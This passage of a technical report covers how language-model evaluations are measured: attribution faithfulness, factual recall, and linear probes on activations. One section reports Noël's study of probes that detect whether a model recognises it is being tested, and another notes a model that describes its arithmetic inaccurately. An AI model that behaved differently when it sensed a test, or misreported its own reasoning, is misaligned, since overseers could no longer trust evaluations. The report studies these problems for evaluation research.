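$$\text{PCC} = \frac{\sum_i (o_i-\bar{o})(w_i-\bar{w})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (o_i-\bar{o})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (w_i-\bar{w})^2}}$$

A word that appears in only one version gets the value 0 in the other. Shen and colleagues left out sentences whose structure had changed, because the words in the two versions are hard to match. They also averaged only over pairs whose correlation was statistically significant ($p < 0.05$). For a ten-word sentence, that excludes every correlation between −0.63 and 0.63, so the published averages of up to 0.99 are probably too high. MAP has no such filter and is the safer of the two measures.

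### What the Chinese models scored

The main results are for four Chinese models: BERT-base, RoBERTa-base and two sizes of Baidu's own ERNIE. The next table shows BERT-base's results. Accuracy is the share of items, original and reworded, in which the model's top prediction was the hidden word.

| Dimension | Accuracy | F1, attention | F1, integrated gradients | MAP, attention | MAP, integrated gradients |
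|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 61.3% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Semantics | 43.9% | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Knowledge | 7.2% | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Reasoning | 20.5% | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Computation | 1.1% | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

ERNIE-large did better on grammar (67.7%) and reasoning (30.5%), but its first choice was right only 4.3% of the time on knowledge and 0.5% on computation. The models had to fill the gap immediately, without intermediate steps, and calculation suffers most under that condition.

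Models have improved a lot since then. Leading recent models solve more than 90% of the word problems in GSM8K, although some of those problems may have been in their training data. GSM8K problems take several steps, whereas the computation items here need at most two operations. Current chat models only continue text, so evaluators would have to turn each Baidu item back into a question before using it.

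Oddly, BERT-base seems to use the best evidence on the knowledge items in the table, where its answers are worst. It names the right word in 7.2% of these items, yet its F1 is nearly twice its F1 for grammar. The human rationale supports the right answer, so in the other 92.8% of items F1 compares the evidence for a word such as "Germany" with the evidence the model used to choose a different word. Reporting F1 separately for right and wrong answers would avoid mixing these cases, but the high score has a simpler explanation.

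### Scores that chance would give

People marked a much larger share of the words in some dimensions than in others. In the Chinese set, the average rationale covers 20.7% of a grammar item but 51.5% of a knowledge item and 54.5% of a computation item. A rationale that covers more of an item is easier to match by chance. Suppose people mark 10 words out of 20 and a program picks 10 at random. On average, 5 of its picks will be marked words, so precision and recall will both average 0.5. If the human rationale and the random selection each cover a fraction $r$ of the words, the expected F1 is $r$.

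Shen and colleagues noticed that F1 rises with the length of the rationale, but they gave no chance levels. The last three columns below were therefore calculated for this report from the averages in their paper.

| Dimension | F1, attention | Expected by chance ($r$) | F1 from selecting every word, $2r/(1+r)$ | Share of possible gain over chance, $(F_1-r)/(1-r)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
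| Semantics | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Knowledge | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Reasoning | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Computation | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

Most of the difference between dimensions comes from the length of the rationales. After the correction, computation and grammar have similar plausibility, although computation's uncorrected score was almost twice as high, and only knowledge stands out. Selecting the whole sentence would explain nothing, yet it would match or beat BERT-base's attention in every dimension except grammar. The English results for computation are even weaker. People marked 59.7% of the words, and attention in the four English models scored between 0.57 and 0.62, about what random selection would get.

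These chance levels are approximate because rationale lengths vary between items, which usually lowers the expected score slightly. Evaluators who have the items can calculate the levels exactly by shuffling each ranking a few hundred times and scoring the results.

MAP also has a chance level, calculated here from its definition and not taken from the paper. With two random rankings of the same $n$ words, the top $i$ words of one include on average a fraction $i/n$ of the top $i$ of the other. Averaging over all depths gives $(n+1)/2n$, which is 0.58 for six words, 0.53 for twenty and close to 0.5 for long texts. BERT-base's attention scores of 0.73 to 0.85 are clearly above that, but ERNIE-large's integrated-gradients scores are hardly better than random, at 0.47 to 0.56 in the four dimensions other than computation. English BERT-large scores only 0.38 to 0.42 in the same four. Part of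 that shortfall probably comes from added or replaced words, which appear in only one version of the text and so cannot match.

Human agreement is also useful as an upper reference point, since people don't fully agree about rationales either. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of seven datasets with human rationales, reports agreement for six of them. The average F1 between annotators, or between an annotator and the majority, ranged from 0.62 for yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages to 0.87 for checking factual claims. A model that scores 0.6 on the yes-or-no questions agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another.

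### A stable ranking can still be wrong

A MAP well above chance shows that a ranking is stable, but a stable ranking isn't necessarily faithful. A method that ignored the model and ranked words by length, breaking ties alphabetically, would put "barking" first and "loudly" second in both versions of the sentence about the dogs and get a perfect MAP of 1. Attention in the last layer may be stable partly for similar reasons, such as a tendency to fall on certain kinds of word whatever the answer.

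A faithful method can also get a low score, because the model may process the two versions differently. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, tested this with a model whose evidence they could see. One part selected about 20% of the words in a film review, and another part judged the review from those words alone. The researchers then searched for rewordings that changed 10% of the words, kept the meaning and the verdict, and made the selected words as different as possible. For 31.8% of the reviews, they found a version in which the model used none of the same words. When they changed 20% of the words, the figure rose to 50.5%. Rewordings not chosen for this effect would produce it less often, but a model can still reach the same verdict on a similar text from different evidence.

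When Baidu's team changed the structure of Chinese semantics sentences, RoBERTa-base's accuracy fell from 47.0% to 31.7%, so the change evidently affected how the model handled them. MAP was 0.70 for these sentences, compared with 0.88 when the team changed only dispensable words. The lower MAP might mean that the attribution method was unreliable, or it might accurately reflect a change in the model's reasoning.

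Agreement with human rationales is no better as a test of faithfulness. Ju and colleagues trained a BERT model on a reading-comprehension exam, then deleted the questions, leaving only the passages and answer options. The model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases. A faithful rationale would therefore often leave out the question, which a human rationale would include.

### Taking the evidence away

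A more direct test is to remove the supposed evidence and see whether the model's answer changes. ERASER has two measures of this kind. For an input $x$, a rationale $r$ and the model's probability $m$ for its original answer,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \text{ without } r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r \text{ alone})$$

Suppose a model gives "dogs" a probability of 0.80 in the full sentence, 0.25 after evaluators delete "two" and "barking", and 0.70 when they keep only those two words. Comprehensiveness is the drop caused by deleting the words, 0.55, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain, 0.10. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because the prediction depended on those words, and a sufficiency near zero, because it depended on little else. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues removed or kept the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and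 50% of the words and averaged the results.

They also scored random rankings, which makes their results much easier to interpret. The next table compares methods on two datasets, one of clinical trial reports and one of common-sense questions. LIME repeatedly hides random words and fits a simple formula to the model's responses. Agreement with people is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a method ranks the marked words above the rest.

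| Dataset and method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial reports: attention | 0.506 | −0.002 | −0.023 |
| Trial reports: gradients | 0.016 | 0.046 | −0.138 |
| Trial reports: random | 0.014 | −0.001 | −0.026 |
| Common sense: attention | 0.606 | 0.080 | 0.217 |
| Common sense: LIME | 0.544 | 0.223 | 0.143 |
| Common sense: random | 0.594 | 0.072 | 0.224 |

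On the trial reports, attention picked out the passages that people had marked, but deleting those passages affected the model no more than deleting random words. On the common-sense questions, attention scored 0.606 for agreement with people, only slightly above the 0.594 for random rankings. LIME's rankings agreed with people's less than random rankings did, but the words it ranked highest had the most effect on the model. With a suite that reported only agreement with people, evaluators would have chosen the wrong method on both datasets.

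Human rationales can fail deletion tests. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested human rationales from six datasets and found that they often had poor sufficiency, particularly with accurate models. One item asks whether a man who sits on a couch is lying down. People marked "sits" and "laying", which are enough for a person to answer, but the model no longer gave its original answer when it saw only those words.

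Carton and colleagues also found that some scores reflected a model's default answer. A model for detecting personal attacks in comments predicted "no attack" even when it received no text, so an empty rationale for a harmless comment seemed perfectly sufficient. They correct for this by comparing each score with the effect of removing the whole input. If the model in the earlier example gives "dogs" a probability of 0.05 with no words visible, then removing everything lowers that probability by 0.75. The rationale's comprehensiveness of 0.55 is 73% of that drop.

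### When deletion produces nonsense

Deleting "two" and "barking" from the example leaves "Her red ___ were loudly", which isn't English. A model may become less confident because it has lost the evidence or because it has rarely seen such text, and the deletion score doesn't distinguish the two. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that a model's response to text unlike its training data depends partly on accidents, such as its random initial weights. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, so a score that depends on such accidents misleads them.

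Their solution is to train the model on damaged inputs as well, by adding a copy of every training example with the same label but most of the words hidden. Accuracy on normal text fell by only 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on damaged text rose by up to 22.9 points. The deletion scores changed a great deal, with comprehensiveness falling by as much as 24 points for one method of finding rationales. Much of the original score had therefore come from the model's reaction to strange text. However, evaluators using this method explain a retrained model instead of the original, and they cannot retrain closed models.

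Hase and colleagues also gave each method the same amount of computation and compared them with random search, which tries many random sets of words and keeps the best. Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. A good deletion score may therefore show only that a method tried enough combinations.

The way evaluators remove words can determine which attribution method scores best. Ju and colleagues compared three methods on film reviews and found that each test favored the method that worked most like it. One method scored best when the test deleted words, another when it replaced them with likely alternatives, and the third when it replaced the unimportant words with padding.

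The problem is worse for models that continue text and follow instructions. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) counted an altered input as unnatural if Google's Gemma 2B gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences.

| How the important words were changed | Unnatural inputs, model trained for the task | Unnatural inputs, instruction-following model |
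|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Replaced with a mask symbol | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| Rewritten by another language model | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh therefore recommend having a second model rewrite the text. It replaces the 10% of words ranked most important with fluent alternatives meant to change the answer, then the top 20%, and so on up to half. The fewer words it has to replace to change the answer, the more faithful the ranking. By this test, several methods did little better than random rankings. On film reviews, changing the instruction-following model's answer required replacing about 41% of the words with the best method and 45% with either integrated gradients or a random ranking. Integrated gradients may have done worse because it used only five steps. The rewriting model could also use its own shortcuts to change an answer, so outside factors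 can influence this test too.

### Attribution for models that write

Deletion tests were designed for models that choose a label. Work published in 2025 and 2026 adapts them to current models, which write whole passages. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), for instance, sets the vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero and measures the fall in the probability of the correct next token. It then repeats the test keeping only those tokens.

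Another approach hides words at random, with a probability that depends on their scores. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a serious fault in an existing measure of this kind. A method that gives every word a fairly high score keeps more of the text, so the model's output changes less and the method looks better. On film reviews, the measure ranked random scores above integrated gradients, a real method. Random scores kept about 80 words and got 0.132 for sufficiency (higher is better on this scale), while integrated gradients kept 18 words and got 0.089. Huang and Chan correct this by rescaling the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of words, and they repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95%.

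After the correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for both models Huang and Chan tested, a Llama and a Mistral, but on comprehensiveness at least two of the eight real methods still did worse than random for each model. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models need that much context or whether the methods put the most important words in the wrong order. For now, a short list of the words said to have influenced a generative model's output deserves little trust unless it has beaten a random list of the same length.

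Attribution is also harder when a model writes out its working. If a model writes "6 × 14 = 84" and then "The answer is 84", the final number depends mostly on the line before it, so tracing it directly to the question can miss that step. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through both the prompt and the generated text. On two question-answering datasets, this did better than direct attribution in all 40 faithfulness tests on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, by 11% on average. On mathematics problems, the average improvement was 16%. These tests also alter the input, so the objection about unnatural text applies to them, but a consistent advantage over the same base methods is good evidence that the intermediate text matters.

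Evaluators who see only a closed model's output can remove whole sentences from the prompt and compare the replies. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts sufficiency and comprehensiveness in this way. Removal often has a limited effect, because a model can write plausible text from memory. For example, a model may still give a scientist's birthplace after an evaluator deletes the sentence that states it. The test therefore works better with invented facts, which the model can get only from the prompt.

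Word problems are convenient because evaluators can change the evidence and the text still reads naturally. If they change Rosa's 14 days to 15, the right answer becomes 90. If they change the 24 coins she spends to 30, the answer should stay at 84. The homework company could have its annotators mark which numbers the answer depends on and which it doesn't, then check whether an attribution method ranks the numbers by how much changing each one affects the model's answer. If changing the 24 changes the model's answer, the model is using that number, so a faithful method should rank it highly even though no annotator would have marked it as evidence.

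## Measuring what a model knows

The text of Rosa's problem contains nearly all the evidence a model needs, but the model has to know how long a fortnight is. Annotators can't mark that fact in the input, because the model could only have learned it in training. Evaluators can look for it in the model's answers, which works for any model, or in its activations, which requires deeper access.

### Facts as missing words

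In 2019, Petroni and colleagues published LAMA, an early test of factual knowledge that used sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___". A masked model such as BERT counted as knowing the fact if it ranked "Florence" first. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze soon objected that names alone gave away many of the answers. For example, BERT could guess that someone with an Italian-sounding name spoke Italian. When they removed facts that were easy to guess, BERT's score fell sharply.

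Testing each fact with only one sentence is also unreliable, because a model may complete one wording correctly and fail another. Random sampling may also make it answer the same question differently each time. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time, a test that takes one reply will mark the fact as unknown 40% of the time.

### Stored facts and recalled facts

Newer tests ask about each fact many times. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, introduced WikiProfile, which has ten questions for each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model answers every question eight times and a judge model marks the replies. If $c$ replies are correct and $i$ are incorrect, the question's grade is

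$$g = \frac{c}{c+i}$$

The team uses these grades to separate storage from recall. A fact counts as encoded if the model scores above 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that supply the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. In one task the model continues the passage, and in the other it answers a question added to the end. A fact counts as known only if the model scores above 0.5 on all four questions that come without the passage. Two of these are differently worded versions of a direct question, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig. The other two reverse it, as in which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

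Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia. The strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer immediately. When models could write out intermediate reasoning, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. A wrong answer from a strong model is therefore poor evidence that it lacks the fact, at least for facts on Wikipedia, which developers probably include in training data.

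Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the pass rules. Suppose a model answers each of the six questions about a fact correctly 60% of the time. If its replies are independent, it has a 59% chance of passing any one question, which takes at least five correct replies out of eight. It would then pass the encoding test, which requires passing one of two questions, 84% of the time, but the knowledge test, which requires passing all four, only 12% of the time. Comparisons that apply the same rule to both groups of facts are more convincing. For the strongest models, encoding differed by only a few percentage points between popular and obscure facts, but recall often differed by more than 25. Models also did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, but not when the questions were multiple choice, so they could recognise answers that they failed to produce.

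### Credit for declining to answer

A model that doesn't know a fact can say so or guess, and guessing can improve its accuracy score. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) presents a test of factual recall whose main index penalises a wrong answer more than a declined one. It distinguishes this index from accuracy and from the hallucination rate, which is how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know the answer.

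The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. On the recall items in the first section, model A got 80 out of 100 right and model B got 70. Suppose A answered every item, while B declined to answer 25 and got 5 wrong. The last column below gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a declined one, which puts B ahead by 65 to 60.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Score with penalty |
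|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 60 |
| B | 70 | 5 | 25 | 17% | 65 |

The size of the penalty sets how sure a model should be before it answers. If a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points, a guess with probability $p$ of being right gains $p - \lambda(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only when $p > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. The homework company might choose the larger penalty, since a confident wrong correction does a child more harm than no correction. WikiProfile instead leaves declined answers out of the grade, so a model that declined seven times and answered correctly once would get full marks. Under 5% of replies were declined answers.

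### How a probe works

Answers can't show whether a model holds information that it fails to express. To look for such information, researchers train a probe on the model's activations:

1. They give the model many inputs for which they know the property of interest, such as whether a statement is true.
2. They record the activation at a chosen layer and token for each input.
3. They train a small classifier to predict the property from the activation.
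4. They test the classifier on inputs that it hasn't seen.

The usual classifier is linear. For an activation $h$, it learns a weight for each number in the vector and a constant $b$, and gives the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

If $h = (2, 1)$, $w = (1.5, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$, the sum $w \cdot h + b$ is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the probability is 82%. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers. The raw vector is the simplest place to start, but researchers can also train probes on sparse autoencoder features, and some have models describe activations in words.

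In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) used probes to study why models miscount letters. They gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models words from Wiktionary and trained a probe for each letter to predict how often that letter occurred in a word. On words outside the training set, the probes were more than 80% accurate at most layers. When they asked the models themselves to choose among counts of one, two and three, each equally common, accuracy was close to the 33% expected by chance.

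A probe must be tested on questions that were not used to train it. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, recorded hundreds of activations for each question as a model reasoned about it. They kept all the activations from a question in the same data split because these resemble one another. If some had been used for training and others for testing, the probe could have scored well just by recognising the question.

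### Selectivity

A probe can also score well by memorising. Suppose a probe predicts whether a word is a noun or a verb, and the same words appear in training and testing. The probe could learn from the activations which word it is dealing with, then recall that word's usual label. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019. As Datta and colleagues describe the method, researchers give each word a random label, keep that label wherever the word appears, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The activations have no reason to contain the random labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

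$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe with 0.92 accuracy on the real task and 0.71 on the control task has a selectivity of 0.92 − 0.71 = 0.21. Another probe with 0.90 and 0.55 has a selectivity of 0.35. The second probe is slightly less accurate on the real task, but its accuracy is better evidence about the activations because it is less able to memorise.

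Control tasks don't suit every setting. Datta and colleagues did not use one because no word appeared in both their training and test sets. A probe can't have memorised the random label of a word it has never seen, so it would score at chance on the control task, and selectivity would just be accuracy minus chance. This argument rules out memorisation but not other shortcuts. For example, long words tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe could gain some accuracy from a word's length. Unlike a random-label task, a classifier given only the length would measure that effect.

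### Decoding, use and statement

Three claims about a piece of information need separate evidence. Researchers can decode the information if a probe predicts it from the model's activations. The model uses the information if the model's output depends on it. The model can state the information if it does so when asked.

In the Datta study, probes could decode letter counts that the models couldn't state. The probes were less accurate at the end of the prompt than at the end of the word, so some of the information was lost on the way to the answer. The last layers also shifted probability away from the right count. In Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answered "1", the final layer's attention heads moved about 9% of the probability away, and its other main component moved a further 8%. A model can also use information without being able to state how it did so. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59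 by two parallel paths but described carrying the 1.

Testing whether a model uses information in its activations requires intervening on them. Mehrafarin and Konstas copied activations from a model's written reasoning into a run where the same model had to answer immediately. They labelled each activation by whether it made the answer correct, and a probe predicted this label on unseen questions with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B. For each question, they then averaged the successful activations, subtracted half the average of the unsuccessful ones, and rotated the model's activation to point in the resulting direction. Llama's average accuracy over 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when it wrote out its reasoning.

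The intervention clearly affects the answers, but this effect is weak evidence that the model already knew them. The researchers needed the right answers to decide which activations were successful. On a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes", they would collect activations that make the model output "yes", so it isn't surprising that the combined direction does the same. When they used one average direction for a whole task, accuracy stayed at 46%.

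### Why removing one direction does not test use

A more common way to test use is to remove what the probe found. The probe's weights point in one direction in the space of activations. With $\hat{w}$ as the unit vector in that direction, researchers replace each activation by

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat{w})\hat{w}$$

and run the task again. They usually take a large fall in accuracy as evidence that the model needed the information, and no fall as evidence that it didn't.

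Both conclusions assume that the information is gone. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested this assumption by training a new probe on the altered activations. The experiment used five kinds of small sequence model and three tasks: tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of 1s (parity), combining rearrangements of three objects, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. Four training runs for each combination produced 60 models, and in 58 of them the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original.

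Deleting the direction a probe uses may not remove the information it reads, even if the model then fails the task. Suppose a model stores a value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses only the first copy. Deleting that direction leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can still read $y$. If the rest of the model uses the first copy, it may fail the task, and if the rest uses the second, it may succeed.

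Jiang's alternative is an older method called iterative nullspace projection. It trains a probe, deletes its direction, trains another on what remains, and continues until no linear probe beats chance or a limit is reached. The model then runs with all these directions deleted. Jiang reports the loss relative to the most the model could lose:

$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy after deletion}}{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

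If accuracy falls from 0.98 to 0.55 on a task where chance is 0.50, the relative loss is 0.43/0.48, or 0.90. Deleting many directions damages a model regardless of what they contain, so Jiang also deleted the same number of random directions. The table shows some of the average results. Mamba and Mamba-2 carry a running summary of the text instead of using attention.

| Task and model | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
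|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Parity, Mamba | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Rearrangements, transformer | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| Brackets, transformer, up to 100 directions | 0.932 | 0.586 |
| Brackets, transformer, 32 directions | 0.829 | 0.038 |

On parity and rearrangements, deleting a single direction reduced performance by between 0% and 4.9%, which would have suggested that the models barely used the information. Deleting the full set reduced it by between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations. The bracket rows show why the random comparison matters. The activations have only 128 dimensions, so removing 100 random ones is enough to break the model, and the comparison with 32 removed is more informative.

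The exception, Mamba on parity, varied widely between training runs. In one run, 23 deletions brought the probe down to chance, but the model still did the task perfectly well, so its performance evidently didn't depend on having the information in that linear form at that layer. This method can't rule out that the model held the information in a nonlinear form.

The evidence is also weaker for larger models. In two pretrained models of 130 and 160 million parameters, erasure on parity reduced performance by 0.89 and 0.71, compared with less than 0.03 for random directions, but only 4 of the 16 erasures in these models reduced the probe to chance. Jiang's warning about single directions still applies to any model, because the check requires only one more probe, and a researcher who hasn't refitted the probe doesn't know whether the deletion removed anything.

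### One concept, 36 prompts

The wording of the prompts used to build a probe can matter more than the model. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers build such a probe by averaging the activations for prompts that announce a test, then subtracting the average for prompts that suggest ordinary use. The score measures how well the resulting direction separates new examples of the two kinds. It is the distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at the best layer. Two published studies had disagreed about whether this score rises or falls as models get larger.

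Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, then put identical task text in each of the 36 pairs. On four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Under the same test announcement, changing the ordinary-use wording moved the correlation from −0.82 to +0.94. A researcher who had picked only one pair could therefore have published, in good faith, that the score rises with model size or that it falls.

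Four models is a small sample for a correlation, but random variation in the test items doesn't explain the result. Each pair showed a similar trend on separate halves of the items. Directions built from the same pair on different items were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction). Directions from different pairs had an average similarity of 0.375, equivalent to an angle of about 68 degrees. Two other model families also showed both positive and negative correlations.

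The reliability of a comparison between models depends on how many wordings and items it averages over. With $k$ wordings and $n$ blocks of items, Noël's coefficient is

$$R = \frac{M}{M + \frac{W}{k} + \frac{I}{n} + \frac{E}{kn}}$$

where $M$ is the variance due to real differences between models, $W$ and $I$ are the variances due to models responding differently to different wordings and items, and $E$ is the remaining variance. A value of 1 would mean perfect reliability, and 0.80 is a conventional minimum. One wording and one block of items gave 0.018. Adding unlimited items would raise this only to 0.021, whereas adding unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. If models differ as much as the published scores suggest, about nine wordings would reach 0.80.

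The examples used for scoring were also flawed, because most of the "test" examples were multiple-choice questions and the non-test examples were ordinary requests. A classifier that saw only which words each example contained could separate the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also built directions from randomly switched labels, which carried no information about testing, and these directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. Models may still recognise tests, but these scores are poor evidence of it, and a suite shouldn't rank models by a probe built from one pair of prompts.

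### Knowledge as ranking

The best-known attempt to measure whether models know more than they express is by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$, and let $S$ be some way of scoring answers with the model. The degree of knowledge is the share of pairs in the right order:

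$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde{a})\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the correct answer has the higher score and 0 otherwise. A model has full knowledge by a given score if the correct answer scores higher in every pair. The full definition also averages over all wordings of the question, though the experiment used only one.

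This definition lets researchers compare external scores, which use only the model's token probabilities, with internal ones, which use its activations. Gekhman and colleagues tested three external scores: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to judge it. Their internal score was a linear probe on the activation for the question and answer together. Gekhman and colleagues say the model has hidden knowledge if the internal score ranks answers better than every external one.

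One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table gives Gemma 2 9B's scores for six candidate answers.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
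| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks the candidate answers perfectly, yet it gives even the top one less than a 50% chance of being correct. "Knowing" in this sense requires only ranking the right answer above the wrong ones, not being confident in it.

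The full study covered Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with about 1,700 test questions on four relations: who someone married, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. The researchers chose these relations because their answers are hard to guess, since a spouse could be any of billions of people while a capital is one of only about 200 cities. For each question, they took the model's most probable answer, sampled 1,000 more, and added the correct answer if it wasn't among them. A larger model from another family judged which candidates were correct.

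The probe measured more knowledge than the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and relation. The average relative gap was 40%, as when the probe orders 70% of pairs correctly and the external score orders 50%, which doesn't mean that 40% of the facts were hidden. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama, so evaluators can't apply the average to other models. The best external score was always the model's probability of judging an answer correct. These models were therefore better at recognising right answers than at producing them, as the WikiProfile results also suggest.

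In some cases, a model almost never produced an answer that the probe ranked first. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate in 9% of all questions. The share was 7.2% when they also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%. Sampling more answers would help little with these questions. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, but accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been on the list. However, all 1,000 samples came from one prompt without written reasoning, and Calderon and colleagues argue that the model might express some of this knowledge in another context.

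### Does the probe supply the knowledge?

*Inside-Out* trained its probe on 2,000 questions with labelled answers but used no such training for the external scores. A sceptic could therefore argue that the probe learned the knowledge from those labels rather than detecting it in the model.

The strongest form of this objection, that the probe learned the test answers from its training data, fails. The researchers removed test questions from the training data. For marriages, they also made sure that nobody asked about in training was an answer in the test, and that nobody asked about in the test was an answer in training. A linear probe can't learn whom someone married from 500 marriages between other people. Halving the training data also made little difference, which would be surprising if the probe were storing facts.

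The probe could still have learned general clues that an answer is right. Its correct training examples were the model's most probable answers and exactly matched the dataset's wording, whereas its wrong ones were sampled with high randomness. The probe may therefore have learned to prefer answers that look like tidy dataset entries. Evaluators could test for this by adding correct answers to other questions as wrong candidates, since these look equally tidy. Married couples also often share a surname, so a matching surname could be another clue, as names were in LAMA.

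Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, built this kind of control into a test about an ant moving on a grid. The task is to decide whether the ant ends at a given position, and every wrong position is the right one for another item. A probe that saw only the position scored exactly 0.500. With the moves included, a probe on the smallest Qwen3 model reached 0.704 for paths of two or three steps but only 0.581 for paths of four to six, which the model could hardly follow. The probe had 1,600 examples of the longer paths and still did poorly on them, which is good evidence that a linear probe doesn't work out such answers by itself.

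The same study suggests that evaluators may not need a probe to find most of it. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3 models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises, using 600 valid conclusions and 600 altered ones. The 0.6-billion-parameter model answered "YES" to all 1,200. Its score for "YES" was always higher than its score for "NO", but the margin tended to be larger for valid conclusions. Moving the cut-off for a "YES" from a margin of zero to a value fitted on other problems raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

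| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in the largest. The largest model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's, mainly because 113 of them contained neither "YES" nor "NO". Some of the probe's success came from conclusions that sounded wrong by themselves. On the smallest model, a probe scored 0.817 without the premises and 0.962 with them.

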